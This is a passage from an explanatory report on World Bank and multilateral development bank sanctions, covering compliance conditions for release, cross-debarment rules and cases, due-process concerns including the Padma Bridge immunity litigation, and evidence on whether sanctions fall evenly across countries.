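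A company must usually correct what went wrong and adopt a compliance programme, meaning internal rules and checks that prevent and detect misconduct. Miller's slides on the sanctions system give examples, including a code of conduct, bidding procedures, financial controls and training. An individual must usually complete ethics training, and any company they control needs compliance measures too. These conditions still apply to a company that behaved well before the settlement. China National Technical, for example, got a shorter ban in May for cooperating and taking remedial action, but the World Bank still requires it to build a compliance programme before it lifts the ban.

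The ICO measures these programmes against the World Bank's Integrity Compliance Guidelines, which date from 2010. Mondaq's *World Bank's Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines* reports that the Bank issued the first full update on 24 November 2025. According to Jaeger (2026), the Bank wanted to bring them closer to principles the development banks published in 2023. According to Pohlmann & Company's *World Bank revises its Integrity Compliance Guidelines*, companies should now ideally assess their risks every year, across the whole workforce and all business activities. The assessment should cover the technology they use, including the reliability and confidentiality of AI tools. The guidelines now also treat obstruction as misconduct that a programme must address, so staff need to know to answer INT's questions promptly and truthfully.

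A company has to show that it uses its compliance programme, not just that it has one in writing. Some development banks bring in an independent monitor to check. Chambers' *JunHe assists a large engineering enterprise in the mitigation and early lifting* describes a company sanctioned by the Asian Development Bank that gave a monitor its compliance records and cooperated with interviews. The bank lifted the sanction early, in October 2024. The account comes from the company's own lawyers and flatters the company, but it shows what a monitor looks at.

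If a company misses its conditions, the result depends on its sanction. A debarred company stays debarred, so a debarment with a 15-month minimum can last for many years. A company under conditional non-debarment loses its eligibility. The World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 142* (2024), about a project in Vietnam, gave the respondent three years and nine months to comply, with an automatic debarment of at least one year if it failed. In fiscal 2025, one party's sanction was converted into a debarment with conditional release after it missed its conditions.

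A party that considers the ICO's refusal arbitrary can challenge it before the Sanctions Board, but few do. From fiscal 2016 to 2025, the Board issued only six decisions outside ordinary appeals, a category that also covers disputes over successors and settlement terms, and requests for reconsideration.

### How many companies return

In fiscal 2025 the ICO sent notices to 31 newly sanctioned parties, worked with 101 parties on their conditions and released 18, according to Mayer Brown. Some of the 101 were probably still serving their minimum terms and were not yet eligible for release, however well they had done, so these figures don't show a success rate of 18%.

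One of the 18 was a state-owned highway enterprise in East Asia and the Pacific, whose sanction ended in June 2025 after more than a decade. Mayer Brown takes the case as a sign that early engagement with the ICO can speed up a return. The length of the sanction makes it weak evidence for that, although the company's minimum term may have accounted for much of the time.

Mayer Brown also reports that 39% of the respondents the Sanctions Board has ever sanctioned have won release. If this refers to the 162 respondents that the Board has sanctioned in public projects, about 63 have returned. It's tempting to conclude that the other 61% tried to reform and failed, but they probably include several quite different groups:

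- Some are still serving their minimum terms.
- Some have gone out of business.
- Some have no wish to return. A small firm that won a single Bank-financed contract may see no point in paying for a compliance programme.
- Some have applied, and the ICO has found their reforms inadequate.

Only the last group is much help in judging how demanding the ICO is. The figure also excludes the large majority of sanctioned respondents, who settled or never contested the SDO's recommendation. Companies that settle have often begun to cooperate and may be more likely to return, while those that never answered the SDO's notice may have lost interest in Bank work. The overall release rate could therefore be higher or lower than 39%. A more useful figure would be the share of companies that the ICO releases out of those that have served their minimum term and applied.

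## How do development banks enforce one another's debarments?

When the World Bank debars a company for more than a year, four other development banks usually make the company ineligible too, without re-examining the evidence. Enforcing another development bank's debarment in this way is called cross-debarment. The rules are in a treaty of 9 April 2010, the *Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions*, between the World Bank and the African Development Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD).

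Before 2010, a builder that the World Bank had debarred for forging documents could still bid for a road contract from the Asian Development Bank. Only the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) had a procedure for applying other banks' debarments. In 2006 the heads of the development banks had agreed on common definitions of misconduct. They had also recommended that each bank require bidders to disclose sanctions by the others, but a disclosed sanction did not automatically disqualify a bidder.

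The World Bank's *Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions among Multilateral Development Banks* (2010), which asked the Bank's directors to approve the plan, argues for closing this gap. A sanctioned firm could otherwise cheat a second lender's borrowers, and that lender would look foolish for not having excluded it. Exclusion by five banks would also deter more misconduct than exclusion by one.

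Cross-debarment was hard to justify on the existing legal basis for the Bank's sanctions. The Bank's power to debar rests on its duty to protect its own loans, and a company that bribed someone on an African Development Bank project may never have received World Bank money. Management conceded that this was something of a departure but argued that the duty still covered it, because wider exclusion would make the Bank's own sanctions more effective and because a firm that had cheated one lender was a risk to others. The second reason is more convincing, since a lender does not have to be cheated by a firm before turning it away.

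### The designs that the banks rejected

The World Bank originally wanted a joint sanctions board, according to Fromageau (2016), in *Cross Debarment*, an entry in an encyclopaedia of international law. This would have been an autonomous body that heard cases from all the participating banks. The World Bank's paper lists three objections:

- Each bank would have to give up control over its own sanctions system, including the power to write the rules.
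- The banks wanted to keep some discretion over individual cases from their own projects.
- A joint process might affect the banks' immunities. The paper does not elaborate, but it may have been unclear how far each bank's immunity would cover a shared tribunal.

The banks then considered keeping their separate systems but letting each bank review the others' decisions afresh before enforcing them. They rejected this too, because reviewing every case would take a lot of time and money, and two banks might reach different conclusions about the same facts. The company could then sue the stricter bank. So the banks chose automatic enforcement, subject to a list of conditions, and allowed a bank to opt out in exceptional cases.

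The European Investment Bank, the EU's lender, took part in the early talks but did not sign the agreement. It was still developing its sanctions system, and EU courts can review its debarments. If it enforced a World Bank ban, an EU court might examine a decision that the World Bank's immunity normally keeps out of court. The five banks that signed had less of this problem, although the World Bank expected some debarred companies, facing ruin, to test its immunity by suing.

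### The minimum standards

A bank that enforces a ban without reviewing it has to trust the bank that imposed it. Each party to the agreement therefore vouches that its own system meets these standards:

- It uses the common definitions of fraud, corruption, coercion and collusion.
- It follows shared guidelines for investigations, which must be fair, impartial and thorough.
- One authority investigates and a separate one decides.
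- Its written, public procedures give the accused notice and an opportunity to respond.
- The decision-maker must find it "more probable than not" that the misconduct happened.
- It has a range of sanctions and keeps them proportionate, taking account of aggravating and mitigating factors.

The World Bank's system already met all of these requirements, and in some respects it goes beyond them. The other banks can set up their systems quite differently and still comply with the agreement. The African Development Bank's *Comparative Review of Sanctions Practices across Multilateral Development Banks* (2019), by the bank's evaluation office, found significant differences between the five systems, some of them growing. The systems differed in how they defined misconduct, how they protected the independence of their sanctions officials, and how much money and staff they had. Only the World Bank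 had published fully reasoned decisions.

The African Development Bank was also the only one that imposed fines. The review lists damage to cross-debarment among the concerns about fines. A company that can pay a fine in exchange for a shorter ban may avoid exclusion by the other four banks.

### Which bans spread

A bank that debars a company sends the others a notice with the company's name, the misconduct and the terms of the ban. They must enforce the ban as soon as practicable if it meets six conditions:

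1. It rests at least partly on a finding of fraud, corruption, collusion or coercion.
2. The decision is public.
3. The initial period of debarment is longer than one year.
4. The decision came after the agreement took effect for the bank that made it. For the World Bank this was July 2010, and for the African Development Bank, the last of the five, July 2012.
5. The decision came within ten years of the misconduct.
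6. The bank did not impose the ban in recognition of a decision by a national authority or another international body.

The one-year threshold protects companies from a disproportionate penalty. The World Bank worried that cross-debarment could put a firm out of business if nearly all its work came from development banks. The threshold also gives companies a reason to cooperate, because a firm that gets its ban reduced to 12 months can keep bidding at the other four banks.

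The agreement's ten-year limit runs from the misconduct to the final decision, which makes it stricter than the World Bank's own time limit, which covers only the filing of accusations. A slow case can therefore end in a ban that is valid at the World Bank but no other bank has to enforce. The Sanctions Board's March decision against the Turkish company Aktif, over payments during a 2016 tender, must have come close to the ten-year limit.

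Under the sixth condition, a conviction for bribery in a national court does not trigger cross-debarment, but a bank can use it as evidence in its own proceedings. If the bank then makes its own finding of corruption and debars the company, the other banks can enforce that debarment.

### Who can change a ban or refuse to enforce it

Only the bank that imposed a ban can change its length. If the ban has conditional release, the other banks keep the company out until the first bank decides that the company has met the conditions. A company debarred by the World Bank therefore has to satisfy the World Bank's compliance office and cannot turn to a more lenient one elsewhere. But the other banks need to know when a company has been released. The African Development Bank review called for more consistent and timely notices, including updates on conditional release, since a company might otherwise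 stay on one bank's list after another has cleared it.

The World Bank's paper describes how the Bank would handle an incoming notice. INT checks for obstacles to enforcement and consults the procurement and legal departments and the two parts of the group that deal with private business. If nobody objects, the Bank adds the name to its list. Disagreements go to senior management. The SDO and the Sanctions Board are not involved, because the Bank treats cross-debarment as a decision about whom to do business with, not a new punishment.

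A bank can opt out of enforcing a particular ban if enforcement would conflict with its "legal or other institutional considerations". The wording is deliberately vague. Suppose a company has confessed to past fraud under the World Bank's voluntary disclosure programme, which promises confidentiality and no debarment for what the company discloses. If the Asian Development Bank then debars the company, the World Bank might have to break its promise to enforce the ban. Explaining a refusal would reveal that the company was in the programme, so a bank that opts out need not give reasons, though it must notify the others in writing.

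The World Bank expected to use the opt-out mainly for companies in that programme and for companies that had already settled with it over the same conduct without being debarred. It also had in mind bans so broad that they would hinder other banks' development work. When one bank opts out of a ban, the others must still enforce it. The Bank warned that frequent use would endanger the system's credibility, but Fromageau found that no bank had used the clause by early 2016. A bank can also decline to enforce a ban without opting out, if it thinks the ban fails one of the six conditions.

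A bank can still bring a separate case if it believes a company has committed further misconduct on the bank's own projects. Any resulting ban may run at the same time as the first or after it.

### Testing the conditions on recent cases

In July 2025 the World Bank (2025) debarred GenKey, a Dutch biometrics company, for 18 months. GenKey had failed to disclose commissions for an agent on a contract in Liberia, which the Bank blamed on the company's poor internal controls. The ban met the conditions for cross-debarment because the misconduct was fraud, the decision was public and the project had begun only in 2017. The Bank announced that the ban qualified, and the other banks did debar GenKey, according to Mayer Brown's *Multilateral Development Bank Sanctions* (2025). According to Orrick, the African Development Bank debarred the subsidiary GenKey Africa for the same period as the World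 Bank.

GenKey's debarment had already been shortened because the company cooperated, accepted responsibility and agreed not to seek new contracts. If the settlement had shortened it by another six months, the other banks would not have had to enforce it.

Later that month the World Bank debarred Thi Son, a Vietnamese timber trader, for at least one year. Thi Son had refused to hand over documents about an urban development project. This ban appears to fail two of the conditions. Its only ground is obstruction, which is not one of the four listed practices, and its initial period is exactly one year. The agreement requires more than one year, although some summaries give the threshold as "at least one year". In September 2025 the World Bank imposed the same minimum ban on another company, Construction 492, for obstructing an audit of its bid to build a bridge under the same project.

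Neither company can return to World Bank projects until it complies with the Bank's audit requests. If the companies never comply, their bans could last for decades, but the other banks would still have no duty to enforce them, because only the initial period of a ban counts under the agreement.

This gives a company whose books would prove fraud an incentive to keep them closed. Opening them risks a ban at five banks, while refusing might bring only the one-year minimum at one bank. The SDO can recommend a longer ban for obstruction, and the company stays out of World Bank projects for as long as it refuses. But refusal could still be less damaging for a firm that gets most of its work from, say, the Asian Development Bank.

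### Does obstruction count now?

The banks left obstruction out of the agreement because in 2010 the World Bank was the only one of them that punished it. The EBRD now prohibits it too, and Mayer Brown describes it as one of five practices on which the banks' rules are effectively harmonised.

However, the banks can all prohibit obstruction without agreeing to enforce one another's bans for it. The 2010 agreement lists four practices, and obstruction is not among them. A DevelopmentAid brief on cross-debarment (2021) and a more recent guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *The risk of cross debarment by multilateral development banks*, list the same four. There is no sign that the parties have amended the agreement, so the other banks probably still do not enforce a ban for obstruction alone, however long it is.

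Obstruction can still lengthen the ban that other banks enforce if the company also committed one of the listed practices. The agreement covers bans that rest only partly on a listed practice, and the other banks must enforce the full term. Yunnan Anry, for example, was banned for at least three years for collusion and obstruction together. If its ban meets the other conditions, the other banks cannot deduct the part that punishes obstruction. Combined cases may be fairly common, since Mayer Brown reports that a third of the World Bank's matters in fiscal 2025 included obstruction.

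### Bans on either side of the one-year line

The threshold can produce odd results because it depends on the length of the debarment, not the seriousness of the misconduct. In December 2025 the World Bank (2025) imposed a 24-month sanction on the Turkish company Kontrolmatik. It had submitted fabricated documents about its past work and impersonated a third party to verify them, and an employee then lied to the Bank's investigators. This looks worse than GenKey's failure to disclose commissions. But only the first 12 months are a debarment. If Kontrolmatik meets its conditions, it spends the second 12 months under conditional non-debarment, during which it can bid. The initial debarment does not exceed one year, so the other banks apparently need not enforce it.

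In September 2026, the African Development Bank debarred China Railway 20th Bureau for 13 months for fraud on a road programme in Cameroon. The ban also covers the company's affiliates around the world. The bank's statement, in allAfrica's *African Development Bank Debars China Railway 20th Bureau Group Corporation Ltd* (2026), mentions only the bank's own projects. But the World Bank and the other three banks should also enforce the ban, because it is public, is for a listed practice and is longer than a year, unless the misconduct is more than ten years old. Thirteen months is the shortest ban in whole months that qualifies for enforcement by the other banks, and the African Development Bank may well have chosen it for that reason.

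A day later the same bank announced a 12-month conditional non-debarment of KEEPS, a construction company in Somaliland, also for fraud (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Imposes a 12-Month Conditional Non-Debarment On Keeps Construction Company*, 2026). Because the company was not debarred, the other banks have no ban to enforce.

### How many bans spread

Pinsent Masons gives the World Bank Group's figures for fiscal 2018 to 2022, and Mayer Brown those for fiscal 2025:

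| Fiscal year | Other banks' debarments that the World Bank recognised | World Bank debarments eligible for enforcement by the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 73 | 66 |
| 2019 | 33 | 39 |
| 2020 | 72 | 38 |
| 2021 | 92 | 45 |
| 2022 | 72 | 28 |
| 2025 | 20 | 26 |

The 2025 figure in the last column is the number of debarments that the Bank reported to the other banks. All 28 debarments in its own cases that year were long enough to qualify, and the Bank reported all but two. Those two may have failed a different condition, such as the ten-year limit, or the Bank may have reported them after the year ended.

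From 2018 to 2022 the World Bank recognised 342 debarments from other development banks and issued 216 that were eligible for recognition elsewhere. These totals count names, and a single case can produce hundreds of them, so they don't show that the other banks catch more wrongdoers. In 2013 the World Bank debarred SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian construction firm, along with 196 of its affiliates, and the other four banks enforced all 197 bans. Fromageau counts 1,167 bans enforced by the five banks together that year, up from 317 the year before. SNC-Lavalin and its affiliates account for 788 of the 1,167, or about two-thirds.

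The Asian Development Bank's 2024 figures, reported by Mayer Brown, have the same problem. The bank sanctioned ten firms and three individuals, then extended the sanctions to 529 affiliated firms. It submitted one firm and 227 affiliates to the other banks for cross-debarment, and enforced other banks' bans on 87 firms and nine individuals.

Only one of the ten firms went to the other banks, perhaps partly because some of the ten received short bans or conditional non-debarments. But the Asian Development Bank also keeps many of its debarments secret, and other banks cannot enforce a secret ban. According to OpenSanctions' *Asian Development Bank Sanctions*, the bank's public register covers repeat offenders, firms that broke the terms of an earlier sanction, firms that the bank cannot contact, and firms that other banks debarred. A first-time offender that the bank can contact generally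 stays off the public register and can keep bidding for World Bank projects. Under the 2010 agreement, however, a first-time offender debarred by the World Bank also loses access to Asian Development Bank projects.

### Lenders outside the agreement

Another development bank can join if it meets the minimum standards and all the existing parties consent. In 2016 Fromageau reported that the Islamic Development Bank intended to join, but Mayer Brown still listed only the original five in November 2025. The European Investment Bank remains outside, as does the New Development Bank, founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The New Development Bank has its own *Anti-Corruption, Anti-Fraud and Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2019), but it is unclear whether it applies the five banks' bans.

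A lender can use the list without joining the agreement, because the names are public and it can decide whose contracts to finance. Pinsent Masons warns companies that some development banks outside the agreement enforce its parties' debarments under their own internal rules. Japan's aid agency has also indicated that it might recognise them.

The clearest example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), whose policy on misconduct provided for cross-debarment from the start ("The World and Japan" Database, 2016). *AIIB voluntarily adopts MDBs' cross-debarment list* (Ravelo, 2017) reports that the bank adopted the five banks' list on its own initiative in March 2017, shutting out nearly 1,000 firms and individuals. Its head of compliance said at the time that the bank hoped to join the agreement eventually. It has not joined, but it still recognises the five banks' sanctions alongside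 its own in its *List of Debarred Entities*. It also works closely with the parties to the agreement. In November 2025 it hosted a conference of the banks' appeal bodies, where its judges sat in a mock trial with judges from the World Bank, the EBRD and the Asian Development Bank, according to the World Bank.

Adopting the list protects the AIIB's projects from firms that the other banks have debarred, but it doesn't oblige those banks to enforce the AIIB's own bans. In July 2025 the AIIB debarred Akkord for five years for multiple misrepresentations in its bids for a road contract in Uzbekistan. If the World Bank had imposed that ban, four other banks would have had to enforce it. Because the AIIB imposed it instead, any of the five parties to the agreement that wants to exclude Akkord must find its own grounds.

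## Is the process fair to the accused?

A company that takes its case to the Sanctions Board gets a reasonably fair hearing from people who do not work for the Bank. But few companies get that far, and some that do have already spent years under suspension. No outside court reviews the Bank's actions afterward.

How much protection the accused should get depends on whether debarment is a business decision or a punishment. A lender choosing whom to do business with need not offer a hearing at all, but a company being punished should have something close to the protections of a trial. The World Bank intends its sanctions both to protect its funds, as a lender's business decision would, and to deter misconduct, as a punishment would.

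Insiders wrote some of the main legal studies of the system. Anne-Marie Leroy and Frank Fariello, who published a study of its reforms in 2012, were Bank lawyers. Pascale Dubois, who compared it with the American system the same year, was then the SDO. Also in 2012, two outside academics, Laurence Boisson de Chazournes and Edouard Fromageau, asked what remedies it gives the accused. Søreide and colleagues worry instead that the Bank has paid more attention to due process than to whether its sanctions work.

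### Who judges, and how independent are they?

All seven members of the Sanctions Board now come from outside the Bank. The National Law Review describes an earlier version with four outside members and three of the Bank's senior staff. The Bank's governing body, its executive directors, still appoints the members. According to the World Bank, current staff cannot serve, but this rule does not by itself exclude former staff. The Board can also ask the Bank's own General Counsel for advice when it is unsure what a rule means.

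The Board's record is the best answer to doubts about its independence. It ruled against INT in both of its fiscal 2025 decisions, and in one of them, Decision No. 144, it rejected a case that looked strong. A Chinese contractor had won a contract worth about $11 million on a flood-control project in Laibin. Chinese courts had already issued verdicts against individuals over bribes to steer the contract to the company. According to the verdicts, a man the company had named as its representative in the bid gave an official a bag of cash.

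In its first submissions, the company did not deny that the bribes were paid, but argued that the men involved had acted for themselves. INT replied that the company used loosely supervised representatives to chase contracts and was responsible for what they did. The SDO recommended a ban of at least four and a half years, later reduced to four. The World Bank's Sanctions Board found insufficient evidence of corruption, and also of a separate charge that the company had misrepresented which staff were working on the project. The Board also had to choose between two sets of definitions of misconduct. It chose the set that might help the company slightly, because the other might have made INT's case easier to prove.

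The Board has also sanctioned a respondent after a national criminal court found him not guilty on the same allegations. LexBlog reports that in Decision No. 136, about a flu-preparedness project in Romania, the acquittal did not sway the Board, which debarred him for two years.

Mayer Brown observes that the Board often imposes shorter bans than the SDO recommends. This is weaker evidence of independence, because part of the difference is credit for time under suspension. In the Liberian case, the Board's minimum ban was 33 months shorter than the SDO's, and time under suspension accounts for 14 of those months.

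Publication is a stronger protection. The Bank has published the Board's decisions in full since 2011, so a company can see how the Board treated similar evidence in past cases, and outsiders can check whether the Board is consistent. For decisions before 2011, there is only a digest of what the Board held.

### A finding of "more likely than not"

If the Board thinks there is a 55% chance that a builder paid a bribe, it must find the builder liable and can debar it for years, whereas a criminal court would have to acquit. The same standard of proof applies whether the sanction is a reprimand or an indefinite ban.

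The Bank calls this an administrative process, which makes its low standard of proof easier to defend. Nobody goes to prison, and a lender that waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt would keep financing firms that had probably cheated it. The US government also debars its own contractors on the balance of the evidence. But a company debarred by the World Bank cannot ask a court to review the decision, as an American contractor can.

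The shift in the burden of proof from INT to the company is probably less harsh than it sounds. If the Board has already weighed both sides' evidence and sided with INT, the company would lose even without the shift. The shift matters most to a company that offers no explanation for suspicious facts.

In most cases, the evidence against the accused company never has to meet even this standard. Half of sanctioned respondents did not contest the SDO's recommendation, so the evidence against them had to meet only the SDO's looser test. The evidence against companies that settled did not have to meet even that test.

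### Suspended first, judged later

In Decision No. 145, a case about Afghanistan and Kazakhstan, the suspension began more than 18 months before the formal notice. INT alleged that a consulting firm had paid $48,000 to another company's account for the benefit of officials at Afghanistan's central bank, and had claimed experience in Russia that it did not have. The SDO suspended the firm and its owner on 21 September 2022, while INT was still investigating, and extended the suspension in February 2023. The notice followed in April 2024. The World Bank's Sanctions Board cleared both on 25 June 2025.

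They had been ineligible for 33 months. The owner was therefore shut out for 13 months longer than the 20-month minimum the SDO had recommended for him, although the Board never found that he had done anything wrong.

The rules limit how long INT can take to file its accusations after an early suspension, but they set no deadline for the SDO to act on those accusations, and the suspension continues automatically in the meantime. The rules also provide no compensation for a respondent that the Board clears. Credit for time under suspension helps only respondents that the Board finds liable.

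There is a good case for some kind of suspension, because otherwise a builder could keep winning new contracts for another year while its case runs, even if the Bank has strong evidence that it pays bribes. The SDO reviews the evidence before any suspension, and a suspended company can keep working on its existing contracts. The Bank also limits the damage to a company's reputation by posting suspensions on a website for borrowers and withholding the names of respondents it clears. But the company's reputation can still suffer among borrowers, who are the customers it most needs to impress.

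None of this requires a suspension of almost three years. The Bank's money would keep most of its protection if the SDO had a deadline, or if a suspension ended once it had lasted as long as the ban the SDO recommended.

### Evidence the company cannot see

The best reason for letting the SDO withhold evidence is to protect witnesses. Someone who reports a kickback in a small town may be in danger if the company learns who talked. But a company cannot answer evidence it has not seen, and it cannot easily argue for disclosure without seeing INT's request to withhold that evidence.

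The World Bank's answer has several parts. The test of whether the company can still respond meaningfully dates from the 2023 revision. If the company appeals, the Sanctions Board reviews the decision to withhold afresh. If the Board refuses INT's request, INT has four choices:

- It can withdraw the whole case.
- It can withdraw the evidence.
- It can black out the sensitive parts.
- It can ask the Board to let the company read the document at a Bank office, without making copies.

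INT can also black out the names of Bank staff and of outsiders whose identity is not relevant. If the company objects, the Board reads the full version and decides whether the company needs it.

The Board does enforce these limits. In Decision No. 136, according to LexBlog, it stopped INT from using incriminating evidence that INT had not disclosed to the respondent. But this protection comes late, because a company has to decide whether to appeal before the Board has reviewed what the SDO withheld. A company that does not appeal never gets that review.

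The World Bank can pass a company's submissions to national prosecutors if it thinks this is in the Bank's best interests and the prosecutors agree to keep them confidential. A company that explains itself fully to the Sanctions Board might therefore help prosecutors build a criminal case against it. But the Board can also hold a company's silence at a hearing against it.

### Settlements that outsiders cannot fully check

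The Bank has to publish the full text of the Board's decisions and of the SDO's determinations in uncontested cases. For a settlement, it has to disclose only the sanction and who received it, though it usually also issues a press release briefly describing the misconduct. Outsiders can see that a company got 21 months, but not how INT arrived at that number or what the company offered in return.

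This makes it hard to tell whether similar companies get similar deals. It can also hurt a company that refuses to settle. Suppose two firms are accused over the same tender, and one settles and gives evidence against the other. The Board can share material from one case with the respondents in a related one, but the World Bank expressly excludes settlement agreements, so the second firm might never learn what the first received for cooperating.

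Companies also negotiate with INT under pressure, because they are often already suspended or soon could be. The respondents in Decision No. 145 accused INT of coercive tactics in settlement talks. They also objected when INT submitted its note of a phone call with their former lawyer, who disputed the note's accuracy in an affidavit. The respondents were eventually cleared, which does not show that these complaints were true, but the case shows that failed settlement talks can lead to serious disputes over INT's conduct.

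As a safeguard, the SDO checks that the company settled freely and knew the terms. After that, INT generally decides whether the company is complying with the settlement. The company can appeal INT's decision to the Sanctions Board, but it has to show that INT abused its discretion, for example by ignoring an important fact.

### No appeal outside the Bank

The Board's decision is final. The World Bank states that its sanctions procedure does not in itself confer any rights, and that nothing in it waives the Bank's immunity. The Bank can change the rules without warning, although a change applies only to cases in which the SDO issues the notice afterwards. Yet the same document says that no waiver of the rules may affect the "due process rights of the parties", although in practice a company has these rights only as long as the Bank chooses to respect them.

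The Bank's immunity comes from its founding treaties, which member states have written into their own law. The Supreme Court of Canada considered the extent of that immunity in *World Bank Group v. Wallace et al* (2016). Although the case was about a criminal trial, the Court's reasoning suggests that a debarred company could expect little help from a judge.

### Padma Bridge

SNC-Lavalin bid for a contract worth about $50 million to supervise the construction of the Padma Bridge in Bangladesh, a $2.9 billion project that the Bank was helping to finance. Tipsters told INT that the firm's representatives were planning to bribe Bangladeshi officials. INT investigated and passed some of what it learned to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which used it to get permission for wiretaps. Prosecutors charged three former SNC-Lavalin employees and a businessman, Zulfiquar Bhuiyan, with bribing foreign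 officials.

In 2013, the World Bank debarred the subsidiary SNC-Lavalin Inc. for ten years under a settlement, so the Sanctions Board never tested the evidence.

The four men wanted the wiretap evidence thrown out, and for this they needed to know what the police had been told. According to the law firm Steptoe, the lead police investigator had made no handwritten notes. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees* (2016) attributes the loss of his emails to a "computer problem". The defence therefore asked for INT's files and for testimony from two of its senior investigators. In 2014 an Ontario judge ordered the Bank to comply. The Bank appealed, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the order in April 2016.

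The Court reasoned roughly as follows:

1. INT operates independently but is part of the Bank, so the Bank's immunities cover it.
2. The treaties do not require the Bank to show that it needs immunity in a particular case. The immunity applies without any such test.
3. The treaties make the Bank's archives "inviolable". This protects its whole collection of stored documents from search, seizure and compelled production, and the Bank cannot waive the protection. A copy that the Bank sends to someone else, such as the police, is no longer protected.
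4. Bank employees are immune from legal process for their official acts unless the Bank expressly waives the immunity. Giving information to the police is not an express waiver.

The Court also reasoned that if sharing information could waive immunity by implication, courts in every member state might question the Bank's staff, and the Bank would be more reluctant to help the police. The Bank had argued, with the Canadian government's support, that other countries could use such orders to go after tipsters.

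The defendants would have lost even without the immunity. They were challenging the wiretaps, so they had to show that the files would probably help prove that the police officer knew, or should have known, of errors in his application. The Supreme Court of Canada held that they had not.

The civil liberties group BCCLA, which intervened in the case, argued that an organisation whose investigation leads to criminal charges should not be able to withhold its files from the defence, because they might help clear the accused. Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016) warned that defendants would find it harder to challenge the fairness of such investigations. Steptoe proposed a compromise in which Bank officials would be immune only if they acted in good faith, and clear rules would treat deliberately sharing information with a member state as a waiver of immunity.

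The compromise is attractive in a country with honest courts, but the Bank would have to accept the same rule everywhere. In some member states, an official accused of taking a bribe may have friends in the court that orders disclosure. This risk is a strong reason to protect tipsters' names, but a much weaker reason to protect the rest of the archive.

A debarred company might rely on another clause in the treaties, which allows lawsuits against the Bank in certain courts. The Supreme Court read this clause as giving the Bank's creditors access to the courts, and held that it did not cover a demand for documents. A company that wants its eligibility back is not a creditor either, so the clause would probably not help it, though the Court did not decide such a case.

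### How the prosecution ended

The prosecution collapsed in early 2017 after Justice Ian Nordheimer excluded the wiretap evidence. He had serious concerns about three police applications from 2011, which he described as based on gossip and rumour. The prosecution then called no evidence. iNFOnews' *Ex-SNC-Lavalin execs acquitted of bribery charges after wiretap evidence nixed* reports that this led to the acquittal of the three men still on trial, Bhuiyan and the former executives Kevin Wallace and Ramesh Shah.

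The Jago News headline *Canada court finds no proof of corruption in Padma Bridge project* overstates the ruling. The judge decided that the police did not have good enough grounds to tap the phones. Nobody then presented a case on whether anyone had planned to bribe officials, so the acquittals do not settle that question.

The acquittals do not refute the Bank's case against the company. The Bank applies a lower standard of proof and looser rules of evidence than a criminal court, and it sanctioned the company, which was not on trial. A criminal court can find a person not guilty while the company is liable under the Bank's rules, without either result being a mistake.

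But the collapse of the trial does not help the Bank's reputation. Some of the information behind the wiretap applications came from INT, and White Collar Post's *Corruption Prosecution Collapses After Wiretap Evidence Excluded* concludes that investigators appear to have done too little to check the tipsters' claims. INT may have found better evidence later, but since SNC-Lavalin settled and the archives are closed, the public has no good way to find out whether it did.

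In Bangladesh, the outcome has changed with the government. The Anti-Corruption Commission investigated for 22 months and reported no evidence of corruption or conspiracy. According to The Financial Express, a court in Dhaka accepted the report in October 2014 and acquitted all seven accused. Sheikh Hasina was prime minister at the time. Bangladesh Pratidin's *ACC to reinvestigate Padma Bridge corruption case against Sheikh Hasina* (2024) reports that the commission decided to reopen the case in December 2024, after she lost power. In Dhaka Tribune's *ACC chairman* (2025), the commission's new head claimed that his predecessors had shelved the case despite substantial evidence. Both decisions suited whoever was in power, so neither is strong evidence of what happened, but they illustrate why the Bank prefers not to depend on national authorities.

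### Do sanctions fall evenly?

A process can treat each company properly and still be harder on companies from some countries than on those from others. McLean, Ha and Jung tested this in *Crime and Punishment in Development Banks*, using data on 1,670 companies and individuals that the Bank sanctioned between fiscal 2003 and 2023. They examined which features of a supplier's home country were associated with longer bans. For the 1,629 cases with complete data, they used both a linear model of the logarithm of the ban's length and a negative binomial model, which suits counts such as a number of months.

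| Feature of the supplier's country | Linear model | Negative binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| More political corruption | Longer bans | Longer bans |
| More Bank-financed contracts awarded to its own firms | Longer bans | Longer bans |
| Larger share of votes at the IBRD | No clear effect | Shorter bans |
| Closer to the United States in UN votes | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Higher income per person | No clear effect | No clear effect |

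A rise of 0.1 in the corruption score of a company's home country, on a scale from 0 to 1, goes with a ban about a fifth longer, or roughly seven months on a three-year ban. McLean and colleagues interpret this as a signal: the Bank does not sanction governments, so it may punish their companies more severely to show its displeasure. If they are right, this is unfair to the companies, because the Bank's sanctioning guidelines do not list a corrupt home government as an aggravating factor.

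The data fit a more innocent explanation equally well. Companies from more corrupt countries may commit worse misconduct, cooperate less or have more trouble paying for good lawyers. The models do not account for how serious the misconduct was or whether the company cooperated, although both are among the main factors that are supposed to determine the length of a ban, so the study cannot show that the Bank treats similar cases differently.

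The data also include bans that other development banks imposed and the World Bank only enforced. The World Bank did not choose the length of those bans, so they are poor evidence of its motives.

Both models remove fixed differences between countries, so they mostly compare each country with itself at different times. The corruption result therefore shows only that a country's suppliers got longer bans when the country was more corrupt than usual, not that suppliers from very corrupt countries get longer bans than those from clean ones. The result on votes appears in only one of the two models, and it rests on fairly small shifts because voting shares at the Bank change slowly.

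The evidence of political favouritism is weak in any case. McLean and colleagues also modelled how often each country's suppliers appear in the sanctions data. In two of three models, countries with more votes had more recorded violations, but they would probably have had fewer if powerful countries protected their companies. Closeness to the United States again made no clear difference. This doesn't rule out favouritism at the earliest stage, when INT drops most complaints, because there is no public record of the companies it decided not to pursue.

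The study also does not measure company size, which may matter more than nationality. A multinational can easily pay for lawyers and translations, and can negotiate before the SDO issues a notice. A small builder in Niger may find it cheaper to accept whatever the SDO recommends, whether or not it did anything wrong.

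## How much does debarment hurt, and does it deter?

How much debarment hurts a company depends mainly on how much of its work development banks finance. A company that gets most of its revenue from such work might not survive a three-year ban, while one that sells mostly to private customers may lose little. It is much less certain whether the threat of a ban stops companies from cheating, because there has been very little research on it.

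### A simple test

For a company that thinks only about money, a ban deters cheating if:

*chance of being sanctioned × (profit lost over the ban + losses elsewhere) > gain from cheating*

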